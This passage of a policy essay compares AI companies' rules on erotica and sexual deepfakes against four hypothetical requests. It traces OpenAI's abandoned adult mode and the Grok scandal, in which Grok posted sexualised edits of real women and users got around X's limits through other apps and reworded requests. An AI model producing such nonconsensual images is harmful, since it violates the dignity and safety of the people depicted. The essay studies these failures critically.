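That limit comes from the Model Spec, a separate document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model not to generate erotica in text, sound or images, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. Request A therefore breaks no usage policy, but the model should refuse it. The woman in Request D gets the same refusal, because the rule doesn't depend on whether the person shown agreed.

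The exception for art and science resembles the one in the *Miller* test. But the judges in *Miller*'s companion case explained why a state might restrict material outside the exception, while OpenAI gives no reason for its erotica rule, although it promised in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) to let people create "without arbitrary restrictions". According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), rules that users can't override mostly serve to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. Users can't override the erotica rule either, yet an erotic picture of an imaginary adult causes no physical harm and is legal in many countries.

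A possible explanation is that OpenAI wants to protect itself from "legal and reputational harm", a goal it lists at the start of the Model Spec. The company doesn't connect that goal to erotica.

OpenAI's position on real people is clearer. In the Model Spec, it promises "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, even if it later allows erotica. The likeness clause in its usage policies is also relevant to Request C. Unlike the EU's ban on nudification, the clause seems to cover realistic edits that put a woman in a bikini or remove her veil, because they could pass for genuine photographs. It probably wouldn't cover an edit plainly labelled as fake, though OpenAI separately bans harassment.

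OpenAI's models are also supposed to comply with local law. If a model omits something to comply, it must tell the user what kind of material it omitted and why. Apart from legal compliance, local adaptation in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products may override only guidelines. The rule on erotica is firmer than a guideline, so OpenAI will adjust it to a country's laws but not to public opinion there.

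### How other companies answer the four requests

The general aim of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is to prevent "real-world harm". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The September 2025 version banned sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, but did not explain how a story about two imaginary adults would harm anyone. An early version also prohibited pornographic content.

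Anthropic defines a child as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). Protection for adults' likenesses varies more, because Anthropic forbids users to violate rights of publicity or privacy, which differ from country to country.

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans content created for pornography or sexual gratification. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. The policy separately bans non-consensual intimate imagery and the use of personal data without legally required consent. Google gives no reason in the policy for the ban on pornography.

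Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models released in April 2025, has no general ban on sexual content between adults. Users must obey the law, respect other people's rights and not harass anyone, so whether Request A breaks the licence depends on where the user lives. Meta is stricter on Facebook and Instagram, where its Community Standards have restricted sexual images for reasons of decency, consent and child safety. Meta has said that some users may be sensitive to such images, and that removing them by default helps to keep out non-consensual and underage material.

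xAI, the maker of Grok, adopted an acceptable use policy in January 2025 that also has no general ban on adult sexual content. It forbids depicting "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", and lists this ban under compliance with the law. Read literally, the ban applies to the woman in Request D, since it has no exception for people who consent. The policy doesn't mention bikini edits of real people, which xAI didn't restrict until January 2026.

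The Chinese company DeepSeek bans pornographic, obscene and sexually explicit content in its terms of use, as Chinese law largely requires. National rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate obscene material. Chinese law also protects likeness. The Civil Code generally forbids people to make or publish someone's portrait without consent, and a regulation that predates the 2023 rules requires services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. If a stranger edits the veil out of a photograph of a woman in China, she may therefore have a civil claim, even though the picture is not obscene.

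Civitai, the model-hosting site, allows explicit images of imaginary adults within limits. In May 2025 it banned content that depicts real people, whether or not they are clothed.

The table applies the wording of these rules to the four requests. Anthropic and DeepSeek are known mainly for text, so their entries show how their general rules would apply to a picture. A model's behaviour can differ from the written policy. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

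| Company | A: imaginary adult | B: fake nude of a colleague | C: degrading edit without nudity | D: consenting adult's own image | Basis of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refused, outside art, science and similar contexts | Refused | Refused if it could pass for real | Refused, as for A | A, D: no reason given. B, C: consent |
| Anthropic | Refused | Refused | Depends on privacy and publicity rights | Refused | A, B, D: general aim of preventing harm. C: legal rights |
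| Google | Refused, outside art, science and similar contexts | Refused | Depends on data protection law | Refused, as for A | A, D: no reason given. B: consent. C: law |
| Meta (Llama 4 licence) | Allowed where lawful | Refused if unlawful, harassing or a violation of her rights | Same as B | Allowed where lawful | Law and other people's rights |
| xAI | No general ban | Refused | Bikini: restricted since January 2026. Veil: unclear | Refused on a literal reading | B, D: legal compliance |
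| DeepSeek | Refused | Refused | Probably refused, under likeness law | Refused | A, B, D: obscenity law. C: consent |
| Civitai | Allowed within limits | Refused | Refused | Refused | B, C, D: legal risk and payment companies |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google treat Requests A and D the same way a purely morality-based law would. That doesn't mean their staff agree with Devlin, since the difficulty of checking consent is reason enough to refuse Request D.

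Request A can also raise a child-safety problem. Mistral AI, a French developer, warns that some models can combine what they learned from adult sexual content and from ordinary pictures of children to produce abuse material. The company has committed to addressing this risk in its training data. A company that removes adult sexual content from its training data for this reason will end up with a model that handles Request A badly, whatever the company thinks of pornography.

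### The rise and fall of "adult mode"

OpenAI's attempt to relax its erotica rule is better evidence of its motives than the rule itself. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that he was proud the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that, starting in December, verified adults could generate erotica, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults".

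Critics included the investor Mark Cuban, who doubted that OpenAI could keep children out, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against pornography. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films. His position was close to Hart's.

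The plan depended on software that estimates a user's age. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that if the software was unsure of someone's age, ChatGPT would treat them as under 18, and adults could then prove their age. But a 15-year-old whom the software confidently mistook for an adult would still get adult mode.

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises what The Wall Street Journal learned in March 2026. Adult mode would produce only text, so an image generator would still have refused Request A. At one point OpenAI's software had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so if they were all under 18 and the rate held, about 12 million could have had access. OpenAI said its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof.

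OpenAI's council on wellbeing, made up of eight researchers and other experts, unanimously warned that users could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers also had trouble retraining models that had been trained to avoid sexual content, and that training data with sexual content led the models to produce scenes of illegal conduct that were difficult to filter out.

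On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this and said it wanted long-term research on the effects of erotic chats, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". Investors had asked why the company should risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Grok scandal had added to investors' worries, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. One senior employee left OpenAI over adult mode, saying that AI shouldn't replace friends or family.

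On the same day, OpenAI published its essay on the Model Spec, which explains that training models to obey only the instructions the company thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company had just kept a restriction on what adults may read, for reasons that had little to do with morality in Devlin's sense. As far as the press reports show, nobody inside the company argued that erotica corrupts its readers. The advisers who worried about dependence were trying to protect consenting users from themselves, which Hart thought the law could sometimes do.

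Public morality may still have had an indirect influence. Investors fear for a company's reputation partly because other people disapprove of pornography. An executive who rejects that disapproval may still enforce it because offending the public costs money. We can't tell from anonymous accounts how much this mattered compared with the age errors and the lawsuits, either of which was reason enough to delay.

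Adult mode has not come back. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September 2026 that it still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests. Doubts about how well OpenAI protects younger users have also continued. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the chatbot failed in five key areas of its tests (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, which the company released in November.

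### Investors, app stores and card networks

Investors have the most influence over companies that need a lot of their money. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* quotes the futurist Tracey Follows, who expects large AI companies to avoid adult content and smaller ones to take the business. Fortune (2025) noted that sexual content was a top draw almost as soon as AI image and text tools took off in 2022, so the demand exists. If Follows is right, the large companies' caution will send some users to firms with less reputation to lose and perhaps weaker safeguards for people like the colleague in Request B.

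A small company that reaches customers through an app store must also follow the store's rules. Apple's guidelines ban overtly sexual material, defined as explicit content "intended to stimulate erotic rather than aesthetic or emotional feelings", which resembles the language of obscenity law. Google's store also bans sexual content, and specifically bans apps that claim to undress people. Losing a place in a store can be serious for a company. Apple removed the blogging site Tumblr's app in November 2018 after child abuse material appeared on the site, and a month later Tumblr banned most adult content, including lawful content.

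Payment companies have similar power. Mastercard forbids merchants to use its network to sell images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value". Both phrases echo the *Miller* test, but Mastercard and the banks that handle merchants' payments decide what is offensive, rather than a jury. Their decision can affect sales even in countries whose laws permit the image. Since 2021 Mastercard has also required adult sites to document the age, identity and consent of everyone shown. Its rules therefore restrict sexual images both for being offensive and for lacking consent.

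Civitai's policy changes show how payment companies can influence a provider's rules. The site tightened its rules in April 2025, partly to satisfy payment companies. In May it told users that its card processor was dropping it anyway, because the processor did not want to support platforms that allowed explicit AI-generated content. A few days later Civitai banned all content depicting real people, citing new laws as well as pressure from payment companies.

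The processor reportedly objected to explicit AI content in general, which would include Request A. Civitai kept that content but stopped allowing images of real people. This change helped the colleague in Request B more than the site's earlier offer to block models of people who asked. It was worse for the woman in Request D and for anyone making harmless portraits.

The same pressure can remove lawful material without protecting any identifiable person. In July 2025 the game store itch.io hid its adult games from search after Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to act against games about sexual violence. Many of the hidden games were unrelated to the complaint. Their makers could not go to court and argue that the games were legal, because no government had banned them.

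The card networks Visa and Mastercard handle most card payments outside China, so a merchant that both refuse has few practical alternatives. This weakens the defense that a private company is free to choose its customers and that victims had waited years for legislators to act. That defense would be fair if merchants had many networks to choose from.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these companies can withdraw a model that people have already copied. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted almost 35,000 publicly listed image models adapted to depict an identifiable real person, most of them on the model-hosting site Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96% depicted women. Some of the subjects were celebrities, and others had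 fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

A download count doesn't show how many fake nudes people made. One person may download dozens of models and use none. Some people wanted ordinary portraits, though many listings signalled sexual intent. The count also leaves out models that people shared privately.

Most of those downloads happened before Civitai's ban. The news site 404 Media reported that by July 2025 users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to another hosting site. A host can delete the copies it finds on its site, but not those on people's own computers.

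Licences have the same weakness. Meta could in principle sue someone who breaks the Llama licence, but it would first have to know what that person was doing on a private machine. Stability AI banned sexually explicit content in its acceptable use policy in July 2025, but many people run its Stable Diffusion models at home, where the ban is just as hard to enforce. DeepSeek bans pornography in its own app, but it released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard open-source licence with no conditions on content, so anyone can run R1 without that rule.

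A developer has more control before release, when it chooses the training data. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered explicit images out of that data. Users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and the company loosened the filter in the next version, two weeks later. Many users had kept using the older model, which they already had.

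## What happened when one image generator met many legal systems at once?

xAI's written rules left more room for adult sexual content than those of most large providers, and its chatbot worked inside a social network. Users of X can tag the Grok account beneath someone's post, and its reply appears in the same public thread. In December 2025 xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images. From late that month, more and more users told it to alter photographs that women had posted of themselves, by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis.

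Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that someone who wanted a sexual deepfake used to have to find a tool, get photographs of the woman, generate the fake in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, one public reply did all four. Many laws punish only publication, which is normally a separate step from making the fake. With Grok the two happened together, and X's own chatbot account did the posting.

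### From the first complaints to the first blocks

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images that the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or showed someone undressed, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other top five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. That is about 8,300 an hour, roughly in line with Oh's figure. Both estimates cover sexualised images broadly, not only fake nudes.

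The French government complained first, on 2 January. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective technical safeguards and moderation to prevent harmful images. The companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting them, according to the Associated Press reporters Ng and Tarigan (2026) in *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*.

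On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, later saying it did so to be able to hold abusers accountable. TechSpot found that the restriction stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the phone app, and nothing changed in Grok's separate app.

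The next day, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. The Philippines then joined them, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS saw a pattern of Southeast Asian states moving early to regulate AI. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another on 14 January. India demanded stricter controls, and Brazil called for an investigation. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January.

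### What each government said was wrong

The table sets the wrong that officials named beside the law they relied on.

| Government | Action | Stated wrong | Law invoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Referred images to regulators, 2 January | "Clearly illegal" sexual content made without people's consent | EU Digital Services Act |
| Indonesia | Block, 10 January | Sexual deepfakes without consent violate human rights, dignity and safety | None named in the minister's statement |
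| Malaysia | Block, 11 January | Obscene, indecent, grossly offensive and non-consensual images | Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act |
| United Kingdom | Investigation, 12 January | Demeaning sexual deepfakes of real people, including children | Online Safety Act, which relies on the intimate image and child abuse offences |
| California | Investigation, 14 January | Explicit images made without consent and used to harass women and girls | State law, in general terms |
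| European Union | Investigation, 26 January | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal images and gender-based violence | EU Digital Services Act |

Britain's case fits the consent-based model best. Ofcom (2026) described the pictures as possible criminal offences against the people shown. The English offence of making a fake was not yet in force that January, but the offence of sharing one was, and Grok's replies were public.

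Malaysia's regulator objected to the images in one sentence both for offending decency and for lacking consent. TechNode Global (2026) quotes its list, which includes "obscene", "indecent", "grossly offensive" and "non-consensual". Only the last term depends on what the woman wanted. Section 233 bans obscene, indecent and grossly offensive communications, so the regulator could have acted on the same pictures even if every woman in them had agreed.

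Indonesian officials gave the kind of reasons a British campaigner might give. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens". Alexander Sabar, who heads digital supervision at the ministry, spoke of privacy, image rights and psychological harm. Neither mentioned the Pornography Law in the statements that Ng and Tarigan quote, but it was relevant because a 2020 regulation lets the ministry cut off online services that carry content Indonesian law prohibits, and pornography is the clearest example. The ministry could therefore defend women's consent using a power that applies whether or not the women shown had consented.

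The EU acted under a different kind of law, the Digital Services Act, which leaves it to other EU and national laws to define illegal content. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and a company can break that duty whichever account of the wrong is correct. The European Commission is investigating whether X failed to do this before it deployed Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

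### Did the governments agree on values?

They agreed at least on the result. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", meaning that people agree on how to settle a particular case without agreeing on why. The Grok images made agreement easy because most were versions of Request B or Request C, and a fake nude of an unwilling woman is wrong under both kinds of law. Images of children, which no legal system defends, added to the alarm.

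The same governments would have disagreed about Request A. If Grok had made explicit pictures only of imaginary adults, no real person would have been depicted without consent, and Ofcom would have had little to investigate except whether children could see the pictures, but they would still have been illegal in Malaysia and Indonesia.

Some evidence suggests that the governments agreed on the reason as well as the result. xAI had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since the summer of 2025, but Malaysia and Indonesia did not block Grok then. They acted when users began making sexual images of real women. Officials who cared only about obscenity would have had grounds to act months earlier. But they may not have noticed the mode until the scandal, and thousands of public images an hour are harder to ignore than pictures on a subscriber's phone.

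These governments probably agree that sexualising a woman's picture against her will wrongs her, but disagree about what else is wrong. A provider can satisfy all of them on that point by refusing to sexualise real people's pictures against their will. The affair doesn't show how a provider should handle Request A.

### The rule of 14 January

X announced two restrictions on 14 January (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). First, the Grok account would no longer alter photographs of real people to show them "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This applied to all users, including subscribers. Second, X would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

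Reports disagreed about what the announcement meant. The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* said it was unclear which function X had stopped and which it had only geoblocked. The Associated Press understood the whole announcement to apply only where such images are illegal. The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* interpreted it as a worldwide block on altered images and a local block on generated ones. This last interpretation fits the wording best.

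The difference between editing and generating determines who gets protection everywhere. An edit starts from an uploaded photograph, so it can target anyone who has been photographed. Generating a recognisable person from a written prompt works mainly for people who appear often in the model's training data, such as actors and politicians. On the worldwide reading, X protected the colleague in Request B in every country but left the film star's protection to lawmakers in her fans' countries.

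No legislature required X to apply the first restriction everywhere. A bikini edit falls outside the American offence and the EU's later ban on nudification tools, and probably outside English law. X therefore went further than most consent-based laws. But its restriction did not depend on consent, because it applied to all real people, including a woman who wanted to see herself in a bikini.

The restriction also reflects one culture's idea of exposure. Its example of revealing clothing is a bikini, and nothing in it suggests that X would refuse to remove a headscarf. Indonesia and Malaysia, whose blocks helped bring about the rule, both have Muslim majorities. Some women there could suffer more from an edit that uncovers their hair than from one that X now forbids.

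The second restriction leaves it to national law whether a user can generate a picture of a real person in a bikini. The consent-based laws that don't cover a bikini edit mostly wouldn't cover a generated picture either. French law on likeness might forbid someone to share it, and a Malaysian official might call it indecent. A film star could therefore be better protected from a user in Kuala Lumpur than from one in London, even though the UK law was written to protect her consent and the Malaysian law doesn't consider it. X's staff also have to decide what is illegal in each country before any court has considered the picture.

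Ofcom had already said, in a statement quoted by The Record, that platforms could protect people in Britain "without stopping their users elsewhere in the world" from seeing the content. Under that approach, a picture of a British woman would be hidden from people in Britain, but her relatives abroad could still see it.

SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed any step that reduced harm but objected that this one came after the abuse. The charity wanted strong, enforceable laws that would have prevented the pictures, so that women did not have to rely on a platform reacting to a scandal.

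### What Grok went on producing

An Associated Press test the morning after the announcement showed how narrow X's rule was. Free users could still reach the image editor through a button on X and on Grok's website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California also produced pictures of people in bikinis, though this may not have broken the rule, since X had promised to block generated images only where they were illegal.

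*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, offers the best comparison over time. In a sample of 20,000 images that the Grok account generated between 25 December and 1 January, about half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. X announced its two-part rule only on the 14th, so the rule as announced can't explain most of that fall. The paywall, unannounced safeguards or declining interest among users may have contributed.

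The improvement was also limited to X, since both parts of the announcement covered only Grok there. A user refused on X could still get far more explicit pictures, including full nudity, on Grok's website or app. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding pictures made with Grok's image tool that seemed to show minors, and it reported them to French regulators.

For the following months, the main evidence comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. X had turned down their request for data in late 2025, although EU law gives researchers a way to ask for it. They created ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies page at random times each day and saved the most recent conversations. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected just over 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the team could still retrieve the images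 from 50,041.

The researchers then used Qwen3.5, an open-source AI model, to find conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. The model flagged 2,643. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person shown. Excluding these leaves 1,469, or 2.94%.

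The requests from those 57 users look like Request D to an outside observer. Fontana and colleagues could read the whole conversation but could not establish whether any of the 57 was telling the truth. They also could not rule out that some people in the other pictures had agreed.

All the data come from after X's January restrictions, so the study can't show whether abuse had become more or less common. It also can't show how often the restrictions worked, because the researchers analysed only conversations in which Grok made an image, which leaves out every request it refused outright. Their 3% isn't comparable with the 10% or 50% in the AI Forensics samples, because AI Forensics counted minimal clothing regardless of who asked for it.

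The study does show that the restrictions failed repeatedly. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on several days they exceeded 4% of image conversations. Most were edits of existing pictures, which the worldwide part of the rule was supposed to stop. Users asked for more revealing clothes in 60% of cases, a sexualised outfit in 54% and the removal of clothing or more nudity in 42%. Many requests fell into more than one group. Only 5% asked for swimwear, the clothing X had named. Perhaps X's filters caught the word "bikini" and users chose other words, but without figures from before January this is a guess.

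Many of these requests would look harmless to a filter that reads one message at a time. A user may ask Grok to change a dress's material or transfer a costume from a second photograph. Three-quarters of the confirmed conversations combined two or more kinds of change. Fontana and colleagues conclude that X should check the whole exchange, including the original photograph and the finished image, before Grok posts anything.

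About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The model classed 23% as private individuals, but this figure is weak because the model identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time. Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, was among the most frequently targeted public figures.

Three researchers who labelled a test sample sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate. The team left that judgement to them and acknowledges that it may have missed culturally specific forms of intimacy. A removed headscarf could easily have gone uncounted, so the study has the same gap as X's rule.

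The results also weaken X's case for the paywall. X had said that limiting the tool to subscribers would let it hold abusers accountable. In the sample, 839 users made the confirmed requests. The 170 who made more than one accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users accounted for 20%. If the paywall worked as X described, these users were paying customers whom X could identify. Suspending a few persistent accounts would have prevented a good deal of the abuse without anyone having to decide whose values should govern.

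Victims who complained to X had reason to doubt that it would remove the images. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported test images to X. Over three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. The audit predates the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### How the blocks ended

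Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that officials met X's representatives on Wednesday of that week, and that the regulator said X had confirmed the required security measures were in place. The regulator did not specify the measures, as the Daily Tribune (2026) pointed out, so outsiders could not check them. The Delft sample began less than four weeks later and contains hundreds of edits that X had promised to prevent, though it doesn't show whether any came from Malaysia.

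Indonesia waited until 1 February to lift its block, and it attached conditions. X had written to the minister describing several layers of measures against misuse. Antara reported that Sabar called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". X also promised to comply with Indonesian law, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. That promise covers more than the complaint about consent that led to the block. The Pornography Law applies regardless of consent, so the promise, taken literally, commits X to refusing Requests A and D in Indonesia as well.

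Both governments got commitments from X within weeks, while the British and European investigations are still open. A block is quick because officials don't have to prove a breach first, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for other purposes.

Ofcom planned its own audit of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). In an October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom said it had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X in certain conditions. This fault was unrelated to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it, so Ofcom set aside the duties that protect children from legal pornography and kept those on illegal content. The case now concerns intimate images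 and child abuse material. Ofcom had made no provisional finding by then and promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European case was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three published annual risk reports. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in the reports because it was either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission accepts this, it could penalise X for failing to assess the risk, without deciding which pictures were unlawful. In January the Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026.

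## Should a provider follow each country's law or a common human rights standard?

X's January rule required Grok to refuse some edits to pictures of real people in every country, but to refuse certain generated pictures only where they were illegal. A provider has three main choices. It can obey the law of each user's country and refuse nothing more. It can apply the strictest law on each point to every user. Or it can set a common minimum for all countries and follow local law on everything else.

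| Policy | A: imaginary adult | B: fake nude of a colleague | C: degrading edit without nudity | D: consenting adult's own image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local law, country by country | Refused in Indonesia and China, allowed in much of Europe | Refused only where the law covers making or supplying a fake | Allowed in most countries | Refused where obscenity law covers it; elsewhere allowed, with proof of consent in the EU |
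| Strictest law everywhere | Refused | Refused | Refused, for bikini and veil alike | Refused |
| Common minimum, local law for the rest | Depends on the country | Refused everywhere | Depends on how the minimum defines intimacy | Depends on the country |

### The case for local law

A provider with staff or customers in a country can't ignore its courts, as the AlienChat sentences show. People who live under a law may also have some say in it. Communities can reasonably differ over whether explicit pictures spoil a shared environment, as Bickel and George believed. If legislators in a democracy answer that question badly, citizens can vote them out or challenge the law in court, but they have no vote over the employees in San Francisco who write a content policy.

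These arguments suit Request A well. A picture made in Denmark of an imaginary adult has little effect on anyone in Indonesia, so each country can keep its own rule.

These arguments barely apply to Request B because they concern only what a country forbids. A company without a mandate should hesitate to overrule a parliament's ban, but it overrules nobody by refusing a request that the law allows. No country requires image generators to make fake nudes, so a provider can refuse Request B everywhere without breaking any law.

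Statutes are also an unreliable guide to what people value, partly because some governments never face a free election. Uganda's Anti-Pornography Act was in force for seven years before judges annulled the offence it created. In Maryland, six judges applied a statute while urging the legislature to change it.

### A picture that crosses borders

Suppose the colleague in Request B lives in London. The man who has her photograph lives in an American state with no law against making deepfakes. He uses an image generator to make a nude of her, and a month later he messages it to her relatives in Jakarta.

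A provider that follows the user's law would make the picture, because the American federal offence begins only when someone publishes a fake or threatens to. English law punishes making one, but an English court would struggle to try a man who did everything in America. Once he sends the picture, an American prosecutor would have to argue that a private message to a few relatives counts as publication. By then the picture has reached a country whose Pornography Law applies regardless of consent. If the relatives or the police there think it is genuine, she may be in trouble.

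AI-generated abuse can put women in danger from their relatives. Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation with a helpline for victims, described cases in which such abuse targeted Pakistani women living in Italy and the UK, who later died in honour killings. Its comment appears in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its handling of posts.

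The provider could follow the law of the colleague's country instead, but then it would have to identify her from a photograph and find out where she lives. That would mean running face recognition on everyone whose picture a user uploads. The Oversight Board rejected face matching as a way to protect people's likenesses on Meta's platforms because of the risks of surveillance and bias.

Determining where the user is isn't much easier. A man in London can use a VPN, a service that routes his connection through another country, to appear to be in America. If the provider refuses fake nudes everywhere, he gains nothing by doing so. A user in Jakarta could also use a VPN to get the picture in Request A, but that failure is less serious because it leaves no identifiable victim.

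### One strict rule for everybody

Applying the strictest law everywhere would also protect the colleague, and the provider wouldn't have to locate anyone. But no country is strictest on every point. China jails people over explicit text about imaginary characters, Australia protects a woman's religious attire, and English law covers pictures of someone in underwear. The provider would have to combine all the prohibitions, and the result would be stricter than any country's law.

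Applying every country's bans worldwide would restrict far more than pornography. Iranian courts, for example, have punished women for posting photographs of themselves without a headscarf, so a provider that followed this policy literally would have to refuse most ordinary pictures of women. Each new ban would also bind users in every other country, none of whom could vote on it.

Hardly anyone defends the policy in that form, but the large American companies come close to following it on Request A. They refuse to make explicit pictures of imaginary adults for users in both Copenhagen and Jakarta, though Indonesian law is probably not the reason.

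Others have called for a common minimum. A January article from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need* (2026), criticises governments for tackling the same harms in isolation and calls for baselines that hold across borders. Blum-Dumontet wants platforms to drop rules that vary with local law and ask one question, "was there consent?", about every picture they are told to remove. That question would set a clear minimum, but a Malaysian official might reasonably ask who authorised a company to choose it. Human rights law may provide that authority, since most governments have accepted at least part of it.

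### Limits for the sake of morals

The main treaty on free expression is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966 and more than 170 states have joined. Article 19 protects expression in any form, including pictures. Its third paragraph lets a state restrict expression if the restriction is provided by law and is necessary for one of these purposes:

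- respect for the rights or reputations of others;
- the protection of national security, public order, public health or morals.

Both kinds of law therefore have a basis in the treaty, because consent-based laws protect the rights of others and obscenity laws protect morals. Human rights law does not reject a law merely because it is based on morality.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets conditions on restrictions on expression. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets these conditions in *General comment No. 34* (2011), which carries weight but does not bind states as the treaty does. A restriction must be precise enough for people to know what they may do, and it can't be enshrined in religious or customary law. Limits that protect morals must rest on principles "not deriving exclusively from a single tradition".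 The state must identify the exact threat, show "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that works.

The condition about a single tradition probably wouldn't defeat most obscenity laws, because Catholics, Muslims, Chinese communists and some American feminists have all condemned pornography, for different reasons. A government that bans the picture in Request A can cite several of these groups. The last condition will be harder to meet because it requires evidence of a specific threat, and Hart could find none. Uganda's government failed a similar test in court. A state could far more easily defend a rule that kept such pictures away from children.

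The European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient with states. In 1971 English police seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a chapter on sex. Magistrates fined its publisher, Richard Handyside, £50 under the Obscene Publications Acts, although the book was on sale in much of Western Europe. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the Court held that the conviction did not violate his freedom of expression. The judges found no uniform European conception of morals and thought national authorities were usually better placed to decide what morals required, because they were closer to the life of their countries. The Court called the latitude it gave states a "margin of appreciation" and kept the power to review how they used it.

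The UN committee took a similar view in 1982, when it accepted, in a case about Finnish broadcasts on homosexuality, that public morals differ widely and that national authorities must have some discretion. It had abandoned that view by 2011. Its general comment states that a "margin of appreciation" does not determine the scope of free expression, and that the committee itself will judge whether a restriction was necessary.

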